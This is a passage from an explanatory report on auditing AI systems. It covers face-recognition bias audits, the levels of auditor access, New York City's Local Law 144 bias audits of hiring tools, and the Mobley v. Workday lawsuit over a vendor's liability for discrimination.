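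### What happened to the products

The updates corrected only gender labelling. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, which a wrong gender label usually cannot do.

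Efforts to collect better data also caused problems. IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. An audit that measures only accuracy rewards better data even when it is collected without consent. Companies can also use such an audit as advertising. Clearview AI, which faced legal action over how it gathered its photographs, announced that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" as measured by a civil liberties group's test.

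In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States over racial inequality, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had passed a law. Campaigners, shareholders and a senator had already cited *Gender Shades* in letters opposing police use, so the study had some part in these decisions, but the protests make it impossible to say how large a part. Many of the campaigners opposed police use of even accurate face recognition, so better accuracy would not have met their main objection.

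### What the researchers could not see

Buolamwini and Gebru showed that the programs failed on certain faces but could only suggest why. None of the companies said what training data it had used or reported its results on the existing gender benchmarks, and only IBM supplied a confidence score with each answer. The researchers suspected that the training data lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender, and that skin colour was partly a marker for these features.

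*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what further access would allow. The table below lists the paper's categories, with examples for a face classifier added in the last column.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Error rates for each group |
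| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | Whether a different cut-off would even out the errors |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Which features of a face cause mistakes; a systematic search for images that fool the program |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of use and the company's own test results | Whether the training data lacked darker-skinned women, and whether the company knew |

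The kinds of access in the table are not cumulative. An auditor with every parameter of a model cannot inspect the data that trained it, and someone with the full set of documents may be unable to run the model. Interviews with staff, which SMACTR's auditors rely on, would add information that nobody had written down.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box tests fall short. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs shapes the result, so they tend to miss rare failures. They cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that learns what the test contains can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Raji and Buolamwini kept the portraits private to guard against this, though the original paper described them well enough for a company to build a similar set.

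*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit should have. It argues that such access yields evidence about the particular system under audit, works whatever the system's design, and lets an auditor try new inputs instead of relying on records of old ones. The paper overstates its case in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, because a company can change the model after the audit, as Kroll and colleagues' example of voting machines showed. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand queries were enough for a finding like that of *Gender Shades*, but explaining the finding or ruling out a rare and dangerous failure takes more than that.

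Companies usually object that wider access would leak their secrets. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They also suggest secure rooms and legal penalties for leaks. The same trade-off between access and secrecy arises, with higher stakes, over access to frontier developers.

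### Which audits lead to action

*Gender Shades* is famous, so it is a poor guide to what academic audits usually achieve. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Academic audits often had no clear effect when they were published, and many only measured bias. Among the studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

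Journalists had the strongest record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American non-profit newsrooms, contributed to a settlement in which the Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Campaign groups did well when they went to court. In Idaho the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for disabled people.

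Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what auditors do besides measuring. The successful auditors learned from affected people what was going wrong, named a specific target, demanded a specific change and took their results to someone who could impose that change. *Gender Shades* did much of this by naming companies, setting a deadline and attracting press coverage.

Birhane and colleagues compared hundreds of ordinary academic papers with the work of two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, which probably makes journalism look more effective than it is. Investigations that had no effect are also less likely to be remembered. The advice to name a target and press for a remedy still seems sound, because outside researchers can seldom impose consequences themselves.

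### Who does the auditing

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tried to find out who audits AI systems. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 survey replies and interviewed leading figures. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". Only 56 of the survey respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 had audited their own employer's systems, 16 had worked under contract and 11 had no tie to the audit's target.

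The survey led to six recommendations:

- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
- Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
- Make key findings available for other experts to review.
- Count real-world harm, with a standard way to report it.
- Involve the people most likely to suffer harm.
- Evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

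The third recommendation responds to experience with commissioned audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products, then required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a confidentiality agreement. Critics said that HireVue had also misrepresented the findings. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had never done an audit, which makes it harder to judge how far auditors as a profession support these recommendations.

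More recent literature suggests that independent auditors remain rare. In the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed in 2026, nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach. Developers took part in 46.6% of them, more often than anyone described as an auditor. Over half the documents did not define an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The figures may understate how common independent testing is, because Davis and colleagues ended their search in November 2024 and included only audits that looked beyond the model, which outsiders find hardest to do. The figures do suggest that developers' staff often do the auditing because they have access to the data and the model.

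### Lessons from nursing homes and car inspections

Other industries solved parts of this problem long ago. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 kinds of audit, mostly American, and four of them show how much the arrangements differ.

| Subject of the audit | What prompts it | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor can examine | Public results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
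| Children's products | Required for all | The audited company | The product, in a laboratory | No |
| California greenhouse gas reports | Required for all | The audited company, which must change auditors periodically | Sites, emissions data, staff | Yes |
| Clinical trials | Complaints | The regulator | Sites, patient records | No |
| Nursing homes | Required for all | The regulator | Sites, clinical records, staff and residents' views | Yes |

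All 13 gave auditors some access to information unavailable to the public. Where the audited company chose and paid an outside auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor first. AI auditing in 2022 generally had neither safeguard.

Raji, Xu and colleagues used these comparisons to develop a proposal with three main parts, which Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) had already outlined. The first is a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors know where to look. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predict how the homes will do at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about bad streets, so a system that only counted reports could direct auditors away from those who most need them. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore want the system to seek out reports from people who are less likely to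 complain.

The second part is an oversight board that would accredit auditors, set standards and discipline auditors who broke them. It is modeled on the board Congress created to supervise financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also earned consulting fees from the company. The AI board could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. It could also choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund.

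The best-supported part of the proposal is that companies should not pay their own auditors. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firms did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors went easier on firms they had visited before. However, the evidence for forcing companies to change auditors is mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the company.

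The third part is guaranteed access, in which a regulator would obtain the data or the use of a model and pass it to accredited auditors under controlled conditions. Stanford HAI reports that Raji saw the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, as well placed to do this because it already had legal powers to demand information. NIST's face recognition tests are a working example. Companies submit their models through a software interface that protects their secrets.

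Accreditation could exclude the kind of work that began the field. A board that required professional experience might have turned away the master's student who tested face analysis systems on portraits of parliamentarians. Raji, Xu and colleagues recognise this risk and want campaign groups, law firms and journalists to qualify alongside academics. They also prefer accreditation by a professional body to state licensing, because licensing reduces the number of practitioners and has not reliably improved quality in other professions. The American rules of 2026 include state registration of auditors, which may raise the same concerns.

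Comparisons with other industries are limited because an auditor of a hiring or lending model may have to decide what counts as a failure, whereas an emissions inspector, for example, checks a number against a legal maximum. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest basing the audit question on existing law where possible, for instance by asking whether an advertising system breaks the Fair Housing Act instead of whether it is biased. They also concede that the parts of their proposal may work only together, since access does little good if the auditor is not independent.

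### Legal risk and safe harbours

Outsiders without a right of access sometimes collect data in ways a company forbids, and companies have responded with legal pressure. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University studying its advertising. Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German group, with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed organisations that had scrutinised it. *Gender Shades* carried less legal risk because the three companies sold their programs to software developers, and the researchers used them as a developer would. Research that scrapes websites or creates fake accounts carries more.

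In the United States, researchers mainly feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that some prosecutors and companies read as covering breaches of a website's terms of service. Christian Sandvig, an academic, and Julia Angwin, a journalist, joined the ACLU in opposing its use against audits. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking terms of service was not in itself a crime under the Act, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. Neither the rulings nor the policy prevents a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's account.

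A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one for AI models in 2024, asking developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A voluntary promise is quick to introduce, but the company being tested writes it and can withdraw it. Raji, Xu and colleagues would instead tie legal immunity to professional standards. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or handled its data carelessly could lose accreditation.

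The EU has gone further for the largest online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators can apply for these companies' internal data under the Digital Services Act. This would not have helped Buolamwini and Gebru, because a face classifier sold to software developers is neither an online platform nor a search engine. An American researcher repeating their test in 2026 would still depend largely on the court rulings, prosecutors' restraint and the terms the vendor offered.

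## New York City's hiring law: mandatory bias audits of recruitment tools

Outside researchers can test a hiring tool only if they have access to it, and the company can ignore their findings. New York City tried making audits compulsory. Since 5 July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

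### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The law covers this software only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Screening counts as part of hiring, so a tool that sorts CVs can fall under the law even if a manager makes the final choice. The law does not cover tools that only look for people to invite to apply.

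The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed the quoted phrase in its 2023 rules. An employer now has to comply only if it does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

Suppose two employers lease the same CV-scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and no other factor more than 30%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other factor. The second gives the score 30% and the interview 35%, so it doesn't need one. Applicants cannot tell which employer needs an audit, because only the employers know the weights. Vendors and large employers lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools covered, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues,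 2024), an interview study of people who work with the law.

### Who has to do what

| Party | What the law and rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or employment agency | A yearly audit, a published summary, notice to candidates | Any duty to drop or repair a tool with poor results |
| Vendor | Nothing | Any duty to commission an audit or hand over data |
| Auditor | Impartial judgement; no part in building, selling or using the tool; no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | Any licence or approval by the city |
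| Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforcement of the audit and notice duties | A central collection of audits |

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and how each group fared. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer has to keep the summary online for six months after it last uses the tool.

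Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess and include instructions for requesting a different selection process, though the employer does not have to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but they note that the law is unclear about whether violations are also counted separately for each system, applicant or job posting.

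These are commissioned audits, since the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Most employers lease their tools, so the vendor often holds the data that the auditor needs, yet the vendor has no duties under this law. (Whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination is a separate question, which the courts have taken up in *Mobley v. Workday*.)

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is a division:

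impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from New York City's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%, and 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%. The auditor divides the rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants, which is the highest of any racial or ethnic group, and gets a ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

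Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include a second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow an employer that published this figure and gave proper notice to keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, but adds that employers must still obey the laws against discrimination.

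Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it can hide how a tool treats the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

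For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely set their cut-off at the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

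### How pooled data can mislead

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The following invented figures show what can go wrong.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for men | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 50 of 500 (10%) | 85 of 500 (17%) | 0.59 | 1.00 |

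At employer A, a woman is half as likely as a man to be accepted. In the pooled data, women do better than men because most of the women applied to A, which accepts a far larger share of applicants than employer B. A reader of the pooled audit would worry that men were at a disadvantage and would miss the disparity against women at A.

The rules allow A to publish the pooled figures. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data too, or if it has never used the tool before. This applies even to an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the employers do not need to have been filling similar jobs. Pooling can therefore hide a gap in one job at a single company in the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for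 not distinguishing ratios for each position from combined ratios.

Pooling data is useful because a firm that hires twelve people a year cannot produce a meaningful ratio on its own. It is less clear why an employer with plenty of data should be allowed to publish only a combined figure.

Readers of an audit report often cannot tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found identical results in reports posted by different companies. They thought reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools probably drew on the same analyses, though they could not establish the cause of every match.

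### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

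These figures do not establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it is hiding or that it posted somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot work out how many do not. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

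The sample also leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Such clients have an obvious motive, since a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence against the employer, while the fine for not publishing is modest and, so far, unlikely. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but they knew of one that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 and did not answer when they asked why.

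### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. Slightly over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies counted differently, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which sounds much better. An audit may contain dozens of ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues counted it if even one was below 0.8.

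The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

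*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The city's own first example has 250 applicants whose category is unknown. Because of them, the true ratio for women, reported as 0.98, could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, which is still informative. The tool selected 18 of 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants, and their ratio, reported as 0.85, could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, a range too wide to be informative.

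By this method, 70% of the published ratios that could be checked might be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues say this is a worst case, since the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

Some audits were only loosely connected to the tool in use. Employers without enough historical data may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. One in six reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers also failed to meet other requirements. The law requires them to publish the date they began using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

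### What auditors said

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners. Getting data was constantly difficult. The employer must obtain the audit, but the vendor often controls the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two kept some auditors from seeing them. One described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get what the audit required.

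The auditors also had a great deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* likewise notes that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often inferred them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population has one.

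Auditors also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for audits, some carried them out, some advised on repairs, and others certified that audits had been done properly. Several thought that working closely with a client improved the audit, while others thought an auditor should give a verdict but no advice. A few early audits were done by another department of the employer being audited, although the rules exclude the employer's own staff.

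Only sixteen people took part, and some auditors with published work declined. But the participants' complaints match the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues later found in the documents.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and repeated the department's check of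 32 companies' published audits.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the test calls to the helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. Reviewing the same companies, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had an enforcement workbook and could call on the city's technology office for expert help, but had largely used neither. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even the Comptroller's review could not show how many employers needed an audit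 and had none.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement, and that the department rarely attempted it.

In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint procedures, staff training, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. These refusals weaken the reply considerably, because applicants who never learn that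 a tool rejected them won't know to complain.

The department became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement and cites extra money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was developing a more concrete AI strategy. Neither development amounts to a crackdown on unaudited hiring tools, but Levine could start one without a new law if the Comptroller is right about the department's powers.

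### A failure or a first attempt?

Groves and colleagues conclude, on strong evidence, that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Few employers published anything, those that did could choose flattering data, and the agency in charge overlooked most of the apparent faults in the audits it checked. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

One of their interviewees compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves the rest. The comparison seems partly right. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations conducting these audits, and some vendors commissioned them without being required to. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapted a general auditing framework to the New York law. Auditors also reported that the process had led clients to document their systems and discuss them internally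 for the first time. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited from that, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who replaced the tools.

The law did create a small market for audits. The case that it also created a method is weaker, since the impact ratio comes from older federal guidelines and the city's rules on pooling made it less informative. The law was more useful in making audits public. HireVue's earlier audit was confidential, whereas anyone could look through the New York audits for the random scores and the missing applicants.

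Wright and colleagues propose defining the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the output. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to file every audit with the agency in a standard format and keep old audits online. These changes would make missing audits far easier to detect. To stop employer A from publishing the pooled ratio, the city would also have to require separate figures from every employer with enough data to produce them.

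## Mobley v. Workday: a court test of a software vendor's responsibility

New York City's law puts no duties on the companies that sell hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is trying to hold one of them responsible under older anti-discrimination laws. In February 2023 he sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. He did not sue any of the employers that had turned him down.

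### The rejections

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) gives the fullest account of Mobley's allegations. Mobley is Black, over forty, and has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and he had been rejected every time. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

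Mobley's CV showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he said people with depression were likely to do worse on them.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software sent it, but the software may have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence. Most applications are also rejected. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs took these figures from a Workday witness. At that rate, 100 applications would bring seven or eight offers, so Mobley's record is striking,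 although an average is a poor guide to one person's chances.

### How a vendor can count as an employer

Federal law forbids discrimination by employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let much of an amended version proceed that July. Her reasoning had five steps:

1. The laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
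2. Appeal courts elsewhere have held an agent liable in its own right when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it.
3. Deciding whom to reject and whom to interview is a traditional function of employers.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function to its software. He cited the overnight rejections and Workday's own advertising, which offered to move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically.
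5. The laws do not distinguish between delegating a function to a person and delegating it to software.

Lin also explained which vendors would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in choosing whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable. This is the most persuasive part of her ruling, because employers could otherwise avoid responsibility by buying software they do not understand.

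The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, since Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting intent. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, it argued that a vendor may be an agent if an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs. Under the Trump administration, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that Lin's ruling survives these changes because it rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". That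 seems right, and the changes leave more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs.

### Workday's reply

Workday denies that its tools discriminate and describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in filings of 10 November 2026 that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters then decide whom to reject. Workday argues that a court could therefore decide only job by job whether it had acted as an agent.

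Customers' control does not by itself defeat the agency argument, because an agent normally acts under someone else's control. Workday needs to show that its customers never delegated the decision. Mobley's difficulty is that an employer that cannot inspect the scoring rules may seem to have too little control to be directing an agent. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can override a result, turn off a feature or cancel the contract.

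Chang would treat a vendor that only recommends candidates as an agent if recruiters approve its recommendations without review. Suppose recruiters at one employer reject every low-scoring applicant without reading the application, while recruiters at another overrule the score half the time. Under Chang's test, Workday would be an agent of the first employer but not of the second. The test is sensible, but it gives some support to the company's argument that a court cannot decide the question for all of Workday's customers at once.

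### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue together in a "collective", which people must choose to join. Mobley only had to allege convincingly that a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations, had affected them all. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this a "low bar". After the parties have exchanged evidence, courts look more closely at whether members' situations are similar, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

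Reports of the collective's possible size often cite 1.1 billion applications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says these were rejected using Workday's software, while Chang says they were processed. Either way, the figure is a count of applications and does not show how many people Workday's AI scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

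In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In its November filings, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Lin ruled in 2024 that it can; no appeal court has reviewed the ruling |
| Was Workday an agent? | Alleged; Lin had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true |
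| Did its tools disproportionately reject protected groups? | Alleged; Workday denies it |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Dismissed, but Mobley may try again if he finds evidence |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Dismissed, because Mobley did not show that it finds workers for employers |
| Can the plaintiffs use California law against Workday? | Lin let those claims proceed in June 2026 |
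| Can older applicants sue together? | Provisionally yes; hearing on 9 March 2027 |
| Can the plaintiffs bring the wider class actions? | Undecided; same hearing |

In one of its November arguments, Workday cited written statements in which the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Rejection alone is therefore poor evidence that AI was involved. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, so the statements can't show whether the features changed anyone's chances. That would require comparing success rates among all applicants.

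### A chain of firms

Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue. One is HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday argued that HiredScore's features were a separate product and did not belong in the case. Lin included them in July 2025 and left the differences between the products for a later stage, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call such arrangements algorithmic supply chains. Several firms, linked by flows of data, together produce a result that none of them controls alone. Each firm can see only part of the chain, and the paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon".

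Suppose a vendor uses a general language model to score CVs out of 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The model's maker then releases an update that slightly lowers the scores of applicants with gaps in employment. A woman who took two years off work because of illness would have scored 73 before the update. She now scores 67, and the employer rejects her.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it probably does not know |
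|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How it trained and tested the model | The model, its updates and the terms of use | That the update affected hiring |
| Vendor | Its scoring method and its own test results | Whether to adopt the update; how to turn the model's output into a score | Why the model treats gaps more harshly |
| Employer | The job, its cut-off and how recruiters use the score | Whether to use the tool; the cut-off; the final decision | That the model changed |
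| Applicant | Why she took time off | Whether to complain or sue | That software scored her |

The plaintiffs make a similar allegation about Workday. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that its software uses signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability.

Contracts then determine which firm pays. In an indemnity clause, one firm promises to cover another's losses. Chang regards these clauses as a reason not to fear vendor liability, because vendors and employers can negotiate who pays. A large bank may be able to negotiate, but a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and the vendor may have accepted a model maker's terms in the same way. Cobbe, Veale and Singh warn that powerful firms can use such contracts to push responsibility onto others. An indemnity clause does not take away the applicant's right to sue, but if a small employer has promised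 to cover its vendor's losses, the employer may end up paying even when the applicant wins against the vendor.

Lin's reasoning might not apply to the model maker in the example, because the employer delegated nothing to it directly. Chang excludes companies that publish a model for employers to run themselves.

### When the software chooses its own tools

AI agents can add companies to the chain of suppliers while they work. An employer might ask an agent to find five people to interview, and the agent might use another company's tool to summarise each applicant's public profile. Nobody at the employer chose that tool or agreed to its terms.

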